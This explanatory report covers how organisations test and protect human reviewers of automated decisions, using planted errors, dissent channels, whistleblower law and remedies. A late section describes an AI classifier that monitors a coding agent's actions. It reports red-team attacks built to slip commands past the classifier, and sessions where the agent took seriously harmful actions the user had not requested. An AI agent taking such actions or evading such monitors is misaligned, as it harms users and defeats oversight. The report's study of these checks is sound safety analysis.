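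Once reviewers know about the minimum review time, they can meet it by leaving files open. Logging which documents they open makes this harder, but reviewers can still click through documents without reading them. A time requirement may even make reviews worse if staff have to wait on easy cases and then rush the difficult ones.

Workload figures are harder for reviewers to manipulate. A person who must finish 96 cases in an eight-hour day has five minutes for each. If competent reviewers need twelve minutes, the employer can tell before anyone starts work that proper review is impossible. Ghanem recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and monitoring the length of the queue.

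### Making planted cases safe and realistic

A planted error must never affect a real person. Anthropic's testers approved only the text of a dangerous command, and airport screeners re-examine the real bag once the false threat disappears. In a benefits office, the safest test uses an invented claimant or a closed file with the identifying details removed. Whatever the reviewer chooses, the software must intercept the decision before it stops a payment or sends a letter. Putting a false recommendation on an open claim would be reckless, because one technical fault could take away a family's income.

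Planted cases are harder to use when reviewers investigate properly, because a caseworker may telephone the claimant or the employer, and an invented claimant won't answer. The agency can let the caseworker request the information from a colleague who knows about the test, or accept that its planted cases measure only how well reviewers read files.

The tests can also lead reviewers to overlook real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it added no false image. Airports counter this with covert tests using real objects. A caseworker might similarly dismiss an alarming file as another test, so an office can tell staff never to treat a case as planted until the system confirms it.

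Planted errors should be as hard to spot as the system's real ones. The best source is errors the agency has already found, including both those that reviewers caught and those that were discovered only when someone rechecked accepted cases. Using only the second group would make the test too hard, because a reviewer has already missed each of them. An agency that wants to look good can make the test too easy by planting absurd mistakes, so someone outside the unit should choose the cases.

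Ghanem proposes a ratio that can reveal this problem. It divides the miss rate for the system's own errors by the miss rate for independently planted errors. Agency A's reviewers miss about 81% of the system's errors. If they missed only 40% of the planted ones, the ratio would be about 2, which would mean that either the planted errors are too easy or the reviewers have the same blind spots as the system. Ghanem developed the ratio for comparing AI systems that write and test software, and has not tested it on office workers.

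Planted errors also stop working when staff recognise them from colleagues' descriptions or from clues such as an unusual file number. Ghanem advises keeping test sets confidential and rotating them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, because the scores then no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

Agencies may also need to keep planting errors indefinitely. If 0.1% of real recommendations are wrong and the agency plants errors in another 2% of cases, about 20 of every 21 errors that reviewers see are planted. The extra errors give reviewers more reason to stay alert, so the measured catch rate may fall if the agency stops planting them.

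### Why the scores should not be used to punish

EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose threat image projection (TIP) scores fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their scores. Using scores this way fairly with reviewers of automated decisions would require far more data than most offices could collect. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%.

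Buser and colleagues calculated how many false threats each screener must see for differences in scores to be trustworthy. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Raising reliability from *r*₁ to *r*₂ requires *k* times as many test cases, where

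*k* = *r*₂(1 − *r*₁) / *r*₁(1 − *r*₂)

On average, screeners needed to see 125 false threats in six months for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9, almost four times as many as for 0.7. In the last six months of the study, the number needed for 0.9 rose to 728, and no screener saw that many. A caseworker who handles 50 cases a day, one of them planted, would see about 125 planted cases in six months. If caseworkers' scores varied as much as the screeners' did, reaching 0.9 would take almost two years, and the caseworker's real ability could change in that time.

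The planted cases must also be comparable, or a reviewer could score badly just by receiving harder ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling results over time, using a large and representative set of threats, and allowing for differences in difficulty.

Even a precise score would be a bad reason to punish reviewers. Reviewers who risk a penalty for each planted error they miss have a reason to override anything slightly unusual, tell each other what the tests look like, and check whether a case looks planted instead of whether the decision is wrong.

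A manager can't ignore a reviewer who catches almost no planted errors month after month, because missing real errors harms people. A low score is a reason to find out whether the reviewer lacks training, time or information, and to check more of that person's ordinary decisions. If most of the office misses the same planted error, the cause may be a screen that hides the evidence reviewers need, which retraining individuals will not fix.

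## Protecting reviewers who disagree

When most of an office misses the same planted error, some of the staff may already know why and have kept quiet. A reviewer who disagrees with a system can override a single decision, report a pattern of errors, or ask for the system to be halted, and each carries a different risk. For example, an officer in HMRC's Child Benefit scheme could override one match because the parent has a job in the UK. After a month of cases, the same officer could report that people who fly out of Northern Ireland and return by land keep showing up as emigrants. Or the officer could ask HMRC to halt the scheme until it fixes the problem.

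An override affects one claimant, and a supervisor can reverse it the same day. Reporting a pattern of errors means criticising whoever chose or designed the system, who is often senior to the person reporting. Asking for the system to be stopped threatens a savings target or a minister's promise, and a reviewer rarely has the authority to stop it alone. A right to override doesn't protect staff who report a pattern or ask for a system to be stopped. They need a dissent channel, a route for reporting that a system is wrong, in which whoever receives a report must answer it and the person who made it is protected against reprisal.

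### A right to override, for platform companies

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is one of the few laws that explicitly protect people who override automated decisions. It applies to companies such as Uber and Bolt, which organise work through an app. Article 10 requires these companies to have enough people overseeing the automated systems that manage workers. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override decisions. The company may not dismiss or discipline them, or subject them to "other adverse treatment", for doing this work.

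Suppose a system suspends a courier for suspected fraud and an overseer restores the account. On the article's wording, the company could not punish the overseer for this even if the courier later turned out to be a fraudster, because the protection does not depend on the overseer being right. "Other adverse treatment" could plausibly include a bad appraisal or a move to worse shifts, though courts have yet to decide what the phrase covers. An overseer who restored accounts in return for bribes would presumably not be exercising the function, and so would not be protected.

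Article 10 also partly protects the other two acts. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, and it must involve the workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the company must take the steps needed to prevent more of them, which can include changing the system or ending its use. The representatives receive the results, so managers can't hide an unfavourable finding from them. But the company is the first to judge whether stopping the system is appropriate.

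The ban on dismissal does not clearly cover everyone who reviews decisions. Article 11 lets workers discuss a decision with a contact person who, like overseers, must have competence, training and authority, but it doesn't repeat the ban. Article 10 requires a human to decide whether to close an account, but doesn't specify that this person counts as an overseer. A company could therefore give both jobs to its customer service team and argue that the ban protects only a small oversight unit. National legislators could close this gap when they write the directive into their own law.

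All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to do so, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed only three, leaving out Lithuania. This may be because Lithuania's changes, though adopted by parliament, don't take effect until January (15min, *Nuo sausio*).

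The delay matters because an employee generally cannot rely on a directive in court against a private company until the government has turned it into national law. Human Rights Watch reports that eight countries had not published a draft law by late November. Germany was one of them, although the upper house of its parliament had asked for a bill in September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The European Commission can take late governments to court, but the process is slow. Germany was due to implement an earlier directive, on whistleblowers, by December 2021, and it was 2025 before the court fined it €34 million for missing that deadline.

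Some governments may also do as little as possible. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that Estonia chose the minimum that the directive allows, after lobbying by Bolt and the delivery company Wolt. Wolt had objected to an automatic duty to change or stop a system that violated a worker's rights, and wanted the duty to apply only where changing or stopping the system was proportionate to the violation, according to ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), researcher Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warns that Czechia might use the directive to weaken labour protections in other sectors.

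### Nurses and algorithmic advice

The directive does not protect a nurse whose hospital uses software to predict which patients will deteriorate. In its *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024), the American union National Nurses United demands that nurses be free to override AI when clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge". In a survey reported by Healthcare Brew, 29% of respondents said they couldn't override the AI with their own clinical judgement. The figure may not be typical of all nurses, but it suggests that some hospitals don't give nurses the ability to override the AI, which they need before protection from punishment can help them.

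In 2026, California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill that would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker, such as a nurse, "based solely on" either overriding the output of a clinical AI system or relying on it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Protecting both choices is important because a law that protected only overrides would give a nervous nurse a reason to override whenever in doubt.

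The bill also addressed the pattern that Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If a patient sued over harm from an AI system, the bill would have barred its developer and the hospital that deployed it from arguing that the nurse's failure to override the system was a "superseding cause". A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between the original fault and the harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he objected that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the state's labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

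The first reason has some merit, but a stricter rule would address it better than no rule. Employers rarely give one reason for a dismissal. A hospital could cite an override and two late arrivals, and the nurse would struggle to show that the override was the sole cause. Under many American whistleblower laws, the test is instead whether the protected act contributed to the punishment. The second reason is harder to answer, because someone must decide whether an override was reasonable medicine or negligence. A panel of clinicians could advise the commissioner on that question, and the commissioner would decide why the hospital punished the nurse.

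Newsom did sign AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed professionals' ability to use independent judgement when AI informs care, as Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains. Licensing boards can enforce it. A nurse could cite this law against an order to follow the software, but it lacks AB 2575's specific ban on retaliation. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 bill, has a similar aim to AB 2575.

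Unions can also bargain for protection. Nurses at Mission Hospital in North Carolina won contract language in 2024 under which the hospital would not use AI without union approval, their union told Healthcare Brew. This gives nurses something close to a collective veto over AI systems, but it doesn't necessarily protect an individual nurse who departs from an approved system's advice.

Reviewers with an explicit right to override can still face ordinary workplace pressures. Call-centre nurses at the health provider Kaiser Permanente say that the length of their calls counts towards monthly performance scores, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026). A nurse who doubts a piece of automated advice and spends ten more minutes questioning the patient may therefore get a lower score, even if nobody retaliates.

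### Three models for reporting a pattern

Aviation, nuclear regulation and diplomacy all have formal channels for staff to report that something is wrong. None of these channels was designed for automated decisions, but they show what different kinds can achieve.

*An outside recipient.* In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

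A pilot or air traffic controller sends NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System an account of what happened, with contact details on a detachable strip. At least two analysts read the account and may call the reporter if something is unclear. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter as proof of the report, and removes identifying details before adding the account to a public database.

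The stamped strip is valuable because the FAA has promised not to fine reporters or suspend their licences for unintentional violations if they file a report within ten days, though it may still record the violation. The promise excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and lack of competence, and anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received roughly two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. That volume is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if the recipient can't punish them and they benefit from reporting. It is much weaker evidence of how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to report. NASA also can't order anyone to fix a hazard.

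A similar scheme could let a benefits officer admit to having approved 30 wrong recommendations before noticing what they had in common. In a small office, though, colleagues might identify the officer from the cases even with the name removed. The recipient would then have to combine reports from several offices or leave out details, which would make the reports somewhat less useful.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a Differing Professional Opinion process for employees who disagree with an agency position on a technical or safety matter. The employee normally raises the issue informally first, then submits a written statement that sets out the agency's position, the employee's own and what might happen if the agency is wrong. An internal panel, usually of three people, examines the statement, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior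 manager, who makes the decision. The employee can appeal that decision and can also ask the agency to publish the record.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner showed that it could withstand shaking from newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running while the agency considered the matter. Peck got what the process is supposed to provide, a reasoned answer from people other than his own supervisor. The rejection alone doesn't show that the process failed, since he may have been wrong about the risk.

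Employees use the process only a few times a year. Everyone involved knows who submitted the opinion, so protection depends on managers obeying the ban on retaliation. In a 2018 internal NRC study of reprisal, some employees who had raised differing views described harm to their appraisals or careers. These accounts do not prove that managers retaliated, but colleagues who hear them may still keep quiet.

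The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats who disagree with American foreign policy can use it to send a message past their superiors to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who share it with the department's leaders. The department's rules have long required an acknowledgement within two working days and, normally, a full reply within 30 to 60. The rules also forbid reprisals.

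Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, was one of the first to use the State Department's Dissent Channel. In April 1971 he forwarded his staff's protest against Washington's silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and removed Blood from his post, and his career suffered for years. In January 2017, about 1,000 officials signed a message opposing President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary publicly said that dissenters should "either get with the program or they can go".

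In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. The government fell a month later. Officials said that the Secretary of State had read the message and that planning was already under way, so it is hard to tell what the warning changed. Staff who sign a warning and get it to the top official can get a prompt hearing, but they have little protection if that official objects to it.

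| | NASA's reporting system | NRC panel | Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the report** | An outside agency that cannot punish the reporter | A panel inside the agency | The Secretary of State's policy staff |
| **Is the reporter known?** | Briefly, to NASA's analysts | Yes | Yes |
| **What the reporter gets** | Proof of reporting, and limited immunity | A written decision and an appeal | A reply, normally within 60 working days |
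| **Who can change the policy** | The FAA, airlines and others | Senior agency managers | The Secretary of State and the president |

An organisation can combine these models. For example, an outside body could collect reports, hide the reporters' names, and put any recurring problem to an internal panel that has to answer in writing. Under all three models, though, the danger usually continues while somebody considers the report. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week, 80 of them wrong. If the organisation takes 60 working days (12 weeks) to answer, the system makes another 960 wrong decisions in the meantime. When someone asks to stop such a system, the organisation therefore needs to decide early whether to pause it, before anyone has settled who is right.

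### Where two warnings stopped

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, people warned about its central problem. The scheme often calculated debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on what the person earned each fortnight. A student who worked all summer and claimed support in the autumn could appear to have earned money while claiming. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced what happened to the warnings.

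In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that calculating debts this way did not fit the legislation. A separate agency, the Department of Human Services, wanted to run the scheme. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not disclose the legal problem and indicated that no new legislation was necessary, so the warning officials had received did not reach the ministers who had to decide.

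In early 2017, the head of Colleen Taylor's department invited staff to come forward with concerns. Taylor, an experienced compliance officer working inside the operation, wrote to her directly and explained how the process was producing debts that people did not owe. The response came from the people responsible for the scheme, who did not stop it.

The Department of Social Services had another chance in August 2018, when an outside law firm gave it a draft opinion that the income averaging was unlawful. The department left the opinion as a draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging until November 2019, as a legal challenge reached court.

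These warnings failed for different reasons, so a single hotline would not have solved every problem. Taylor needed someone independent of the scheme to examine her evidence. The lawyers needed a rule that Cabinet must see unfavourable legal advice. The department needed a deadline to either finalise the outside firm's draft or explain to someone outside the department why it hadn't.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax authority's benefits service, gave a similar warning in a memo in March 2017. During a fraud investigation, the service had stopped the benefits of roughly 300 parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Palmen advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them.

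Managers in the service received the memo but did not follow it. The government started compensating these parents only in late 2019, and parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020. The parliamentary committee investigating the affair published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that December, and the government resigned the following month. Palmen said the service had kept her out of the matter after she wrote the memo. In late 2024, she became the state secretary responsible for compensating the affair's victims.

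The affair is well known for a risk-scoring algorithm, but this warning concerned a fraud team's treatment of a whole group of parents, which no individual reviewer could have fixed by overriding a score. The warning came from a specialist who had applied the law to a known set of cases. That was all the evidence a manager could reasonably want, yet the managers could still decide whether anyone above them would hear about it.

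### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws protect people who bypass their managers, but usually only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects employees, contractors, trainees and job applicants if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. Organisations with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer later penalises the person who reported, it must show that it had another reason.

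A reviewer who reports that a system is inaccurate is not necessarily reporting a breach, because the AI Act does not forbid every poor recommendation. The Act's duties on human oversight of high-risk systems also do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, a reviewer who finds that colleagues approve rejections without reading them may do better to report a breach of data protection law, which the whistleblower directive also covers.

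California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much narrower purpose: regulating companies that train AI models using the most computing power. Its whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act broadly defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

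Hardly any reviewer of automated decisions would qualify. A recruiter who discovers that a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants does not work for such a developer, and a contractor who tests models for one is not an employee. General employment law might still protect these reviewers if they report something illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees.

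A newer Californian law, SB 947, protects workers whom automated systems judge. From July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a human must corroborate the decision with other evidence, according to Holland & Knight. The law also forbids employers from using these systems to retaliate against staff for exercising their rights. It could help a reviewer who gets a low rating from productivity software, but it gives reviewers no general right to disagree with a system that judges other people.

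| Law | Main people protected | Someone who could fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Overseers at platform companies, once national law covers them | A benefits officer |
| AI Act, Article 87 | People who report a breach of the act they learned of through work | A reviewer who reports errors that break no rule |
| SB 53 | Certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced models | A recruiter, a nurse or a contractor |
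| SB 947 | Employees whom an employer's automated system judges | A reviewer who disagrees about somebody else's case |

All of these laws may fail to protect outside advisers. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help examine the algorithm but was met with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Protection from dismissal is of little use to members of such a group because they aren't employees, so they need permission to publish their objections instead.

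### Why no reports may mean silence

If a channel receives no reports, the system may work well, nobody may have noticed its errors, or staff may be afraid to report them. Suppose 20 reviewers have noticed the same fault, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each had a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be less than 0.1%. But reviewers who talk to each other don't decide independently, and hearing that a colleague's career was ruined after reporting a fault could deter all 20.

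An organisation can compare the reports with errors it has found in other ways. If a sample of accepted recommendations turns up 15 errors with the same cause, and the reviewers of several of them say in confidence that they had seen the problem before, the reporting channel failed to capture a problem that staff knew about. An absence of reports is much more reassuring in an office where staff regularly report small faults.

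The number of reports per reviewer is useful for comparing offices that run the same system. If one office of 100 reviewers sends 12 reports a year and another of the same size sends none, somebody should visit the second. A target for the number of reports would spoil this measure in the same way as an override quota, because staff would file trivial complaints to reach it. A rising number can be a good sign, since people report more when they believe someone will answer.

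An office should measure the time to answer from the first report to a decision with reasons, not to an automatic acknowledgement. As with review times, an average can hide the cases that matter most, such as a complaint about an unlawful calculation that stays open for two years. The office should also publish the age of its oldest open reports and separately list requests to stop a system.

The share of reports that lead to change has no correct value. A share near zero suggests that the channel is a formality, or that staff misunderstand the system and need better information about it. A share near 100% may mean that staff report only faults so obvious that nobody could refuse to fix them. Someone outside the responsible unit should check a few rejected reports to help distinguish these possibilities. They should also check some accepted reports, because a manager can record a fault as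 fixed after adding one line to a training manual.

Reprisal is often slower and less visible than dismissal, so an organisation should compare the careers of people who report faults with those of similar colleagues over several years. Suppose 20 people report a fault and four are promoted within three years, compared with 30% of their peers. At their peers' rate, about six would be promoted, but four or fewer would be promoted by chance about 24% of the time if reporting had no effect on careers. A single office will rarely have enough reporters to detect anything except blatant punishment, so combining data across a whole civil service would help.

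This comparison also requires someone to know who reported. NASA removes names, which protects people better but makes it impossible to follow their careers. An outside body such as an auditor could keep the names, link them to personnel records and give the employer only the totals. That body would need strong legal protection against demands to hand over the list.

Anonymous surveys can reach people who have never reported anything. A question about a real choice works better than a general one about culture. For example, the survey could ask whether, in the past three months, the reviewer accepted a recommendation they believed was wrong. In a team of five, people may reasonably doubt that their answers are anonymous.

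A survey technique called randomised response can help reveal problems that reviewers don't report. Each reviewer privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal that person's true answer. If the share of reviewers whose true answer is "yes" is *s*, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5 + 0.5*s*. When 62% of 200 reviewers answer "yes", *s* is about 24%. The coin toss makes this estimate less precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 37%, but that is still enough to show that a problem exists in an office that has never received a report.

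### Protection for careless or biased overrides

Employers may object that such rules would shelter reviewers who override carelessly or out of prejudice. The worry is reasonable, since at some workplaces overrides have made decisions worse on average. But a supervisor can still reverse a mistaken override and explain why without punishing the reviewer.

An employer can also discipline people for how they reached a decision. A reviewer who invents a reason, ignores a conflict of interest or refuses to open files has done something wrong whether or not the recommendation was right. The FAA draws a similar line when it excludes deliberate violations and incompetence from its promise to pilots. Comparing how an employer treats different reviewers can show that it is using carelessness as a pretext. If a manager punishes a reviewer for overriding a recommendation without opening the file, but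 says nothing to colleagues who accept recommendations without opening theirs, the manager is punishing the reviewer for disagreeing.

Prejudice is harder to see in a single case, so the employer has to look at many. Suppose a reviewer overrides 12 of 60 recommendations to refuse applicants from one ethnic group, but only 3 of 60 for another. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so in an office of 50 unprejudiced reviewers, at least one would probably show it. The gap justifies rereading the files, which may show that the reviewer favoured one group, or that the system wrongly refused that group more often and only the reviewer noticed.

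## What to do when review proves nominal

An unusual pattern of overrides can come from a biased reviewer or a faulty system, and most other measurements are just as ambiguous on their own. The table shows what an agency can conclude by combining them.

| What the agency finds | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides and few missed errors | The system is good, or the cases are easy | Plant errors to find out whether reviewers would notice a fault; if they would, consider reviewing fewer cases |
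| Few overrides and many missed errors | Review is nominal | Test the same reviewers on planted errors with plenty of time and no target to meet |
| Many overrides, mostly wrong | Review is doing harm | Require a second opinion before an override takes effect, and find out what reviewers are misjudging |
| Many overrides, mostly right | Reviewers are making up for a poor system | Fix or suspend the system |
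| Most planted errors caught, but many real ones missed | The planted errors are too easy, or the real ones leave no sign in the file | Plant copies of errors that reviewers missed, and look for missing evidence |
| Most errors caught, but no reports of patterns | Staff may be afraid to report, or the errors may have nothing in common | Look for a shared cause, then ask staff in confidence whether they had noticed it |

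Whether an agency has few overrides depends on how often the recommendations are wrong. Two hundred overrides in 10,000 cases is few if 800 recommendations are wrong, but many if only 20 are. Agency B, the imaginary office where 20 of 200 overrides were right, misses nearly every error and adds new ones. Agency A also misses most errors, but three-quarters of its overrides are right. Its reviewers can evidently recognise some errors and may only need better conditions.

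While it looks for the cause, the agency should limit the harm. If the system recommends stopping payments, the agency can keep paying until someone has examined the case properly, although this costs money when the claimant turns out to be ineligible. Better review in the future won't correct past mistakes, so the agency should also reopen old cases, starting with those of people who are still losing money and those that resemble the errors found in its sample.

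### Repairing the conditions

If reviewers catch far more planted errors with plenty of time than in the ordinary queue, giving them more time is a promising fix. If they catch few either way, extra time won't help unless they also get evidence missing from the file, such as a payroll record.

The main practical objection to fixing nominal review is the cost of reviewers' time, because organisations usually automate to save labour. Reviewing 10,000 cases at 12 minutes each takes 2,000 hours. An agency that has been allowing five minutes per case pays for only 833 hours, so it must either employ 2.4 times as many reviewers or cut the number of cases they review to about 4,200.

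An easier remedy is to ask staff for the same justification whether they accept or override the automated decision. Busy reviewers may paste one sentence into every file, so a question with a checkable answer should work better than a blank text box. For example, if flight data suggests that a claimant has left the country, the officer might have to name another record that shows it.

An agency can also add a second reviewer. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In one, the second person checks the first person's decision, and in the other, both decide without seeing each other's answer. Suppose both imaginary agencies try the second version and let either reviewer override. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, Agency A's catch rate rises from about 19% to 34%, and its total errors fall from 700 to about 630. Agency B's total rises from 960 to about 1,120,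 because its second reviewers add far more wrong overrides than right ones. In practice, two people with the same file often miss the same errors, so Agency A would gain less.

Green expects better training and design to help somewhat but doubts that they can be enough. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Policymakers also want consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the reviewer, and rarely specify which should take priority when they conflict, so the reviewer has no clear standard to meet. The limits of training are not decisive, since a reviewer who catches half of the errors may still be well worth having. The lack of a standard is more serious for decisions that depend on judgement, because an agency that can't define a wrong recommendation can't tell whether the changes worked. If it can define one, it should set a deadline and a required catch rate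 before making the changes, and then test again.

The law puts little pressure on employers to make these repairs. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. That context includes caseloads and targets, which providers don't control.

### Reviewing fewer cases

An agency can instead spend the same hours on the cases where human review improves decisions. Suppose that 500 of Agency A's 800 wrong recommendations concern 2,000 people who travelled home over a land border. If reviewers handle only those cases, they have five times as long for each. Suppose they now catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct recommendations. They miss 200 errors and add 15, and the 8,000 unreviewed cases contain another 300. The total is 515 errors, compared with 700 when reviewers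 handled every case.

The hard part is choosing which cases to send to a reviewer. Errors found in past samples are a safer guide than the system's own confidence, and so is whether the reviewer can obtain information that the system lacks. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't assess the limits of their abilities, and even a system that registers high uncertainty may not hand the case to a person unless its designers built in a way to do so. People may also engage more with some questions than others. Claude Code's users, for example, seem to engage more with plans than with permission prompts.

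The agency still has to sample the 8,000 unreviewed cases, or it won't notice when a new kind of error appears among them. The people in those cases no longer get even a nominal review. In the ICO's view, an employer that reviews only some candidates must give the others the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.

### An automated check with limits set by people

Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI system that examines each action before the agent takes it. The classifier blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. People set its limits. For example, Anthropic designed it never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to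 asking the user.

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the planted commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence because Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes and an AI model graded the harm.

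Many users had already stopped relying on the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and those users would probably have had no check at all without an automated one.

Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocks safe commands, the equivalent of a false override rate. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with commands designed to get past it. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, but it still missed 7% of those commands. Anthropic also reports no test of how carefully users answer the prompts that return after repeated blocks, but it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

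Automatic limits are only partly suited to office decisions. A command that deletes a database is dangerous whoever runs it, but no simple check can establish whether a family is entitled to a benefit. Narrow limits could still prevent some errors. For example, HMRC could program its system never to stop a payment if a British employer reported paying the claimant last month, and reviewer fatigue would not affect that rule. It would prevent only errors that somebody had foreseen, so a senior official would need to be answerable for the limits and for any errors they fail to prevent.

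### Treating the decision as automated

If reviewers change almost nothing, the organisation can openly treat its decisions as automated. The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, though it offers this as practical advice, not as a legal interpretation. Its example is Durham police in England, who in 2017 introduced software called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on matters such as whether to send a suspect to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the rating. Under UK rules, an organisation that treats its decisions as automated has to tell people about each decision and let them contest it before a human.

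Letting people contest a decision brings in new evidence, since a parent knows whether she still lives in the country. Suppose Agency B drops its reviewers, all 800 wrong decisions go against claimants, and 10% of those claimants object. If half of the objections succeed, the agency corrects 40 errors, twice as many as its reviewers caught, and avoids the reviewers' 180 wrong overrides.

But the other 760 people still lose out, and nobody objects to an error in their own favour. Staff who handle objections can also start approving whatever the system decided, for the same reasons, so the agency has to measure their catch rate too. It should also delay the decision's effect until the objection period ends.

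This option isn't open to organisations such as EU companies that don't qualify for an exception to Article 22 and Arizona insurers that deny claims on medical grounds. If they find their review is nominal, they have to repair it or stop using the system for those decisions.

### Withdrawing the system

Better review is the wrong remedy for a system that nobody should be using. The EDPS wants organisations to reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, and argues that governments must prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights. Better review would not have fixed Robodebt either. Careful staff could have stopped some of the false debts, but the government would still have been calculating debts unlawfully.

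For systems that do not cross such a line, Green proposes considering how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs discretion if someone has to weigh conflicting goals in a person's particular circumstances. A trustworthy algorithm is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task. The standard is stricter where mistakes do more harm.

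| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with light supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

An agency with nominal review is in effect letting the algorithm decide, which Green's scheme supports only in the bottom left.

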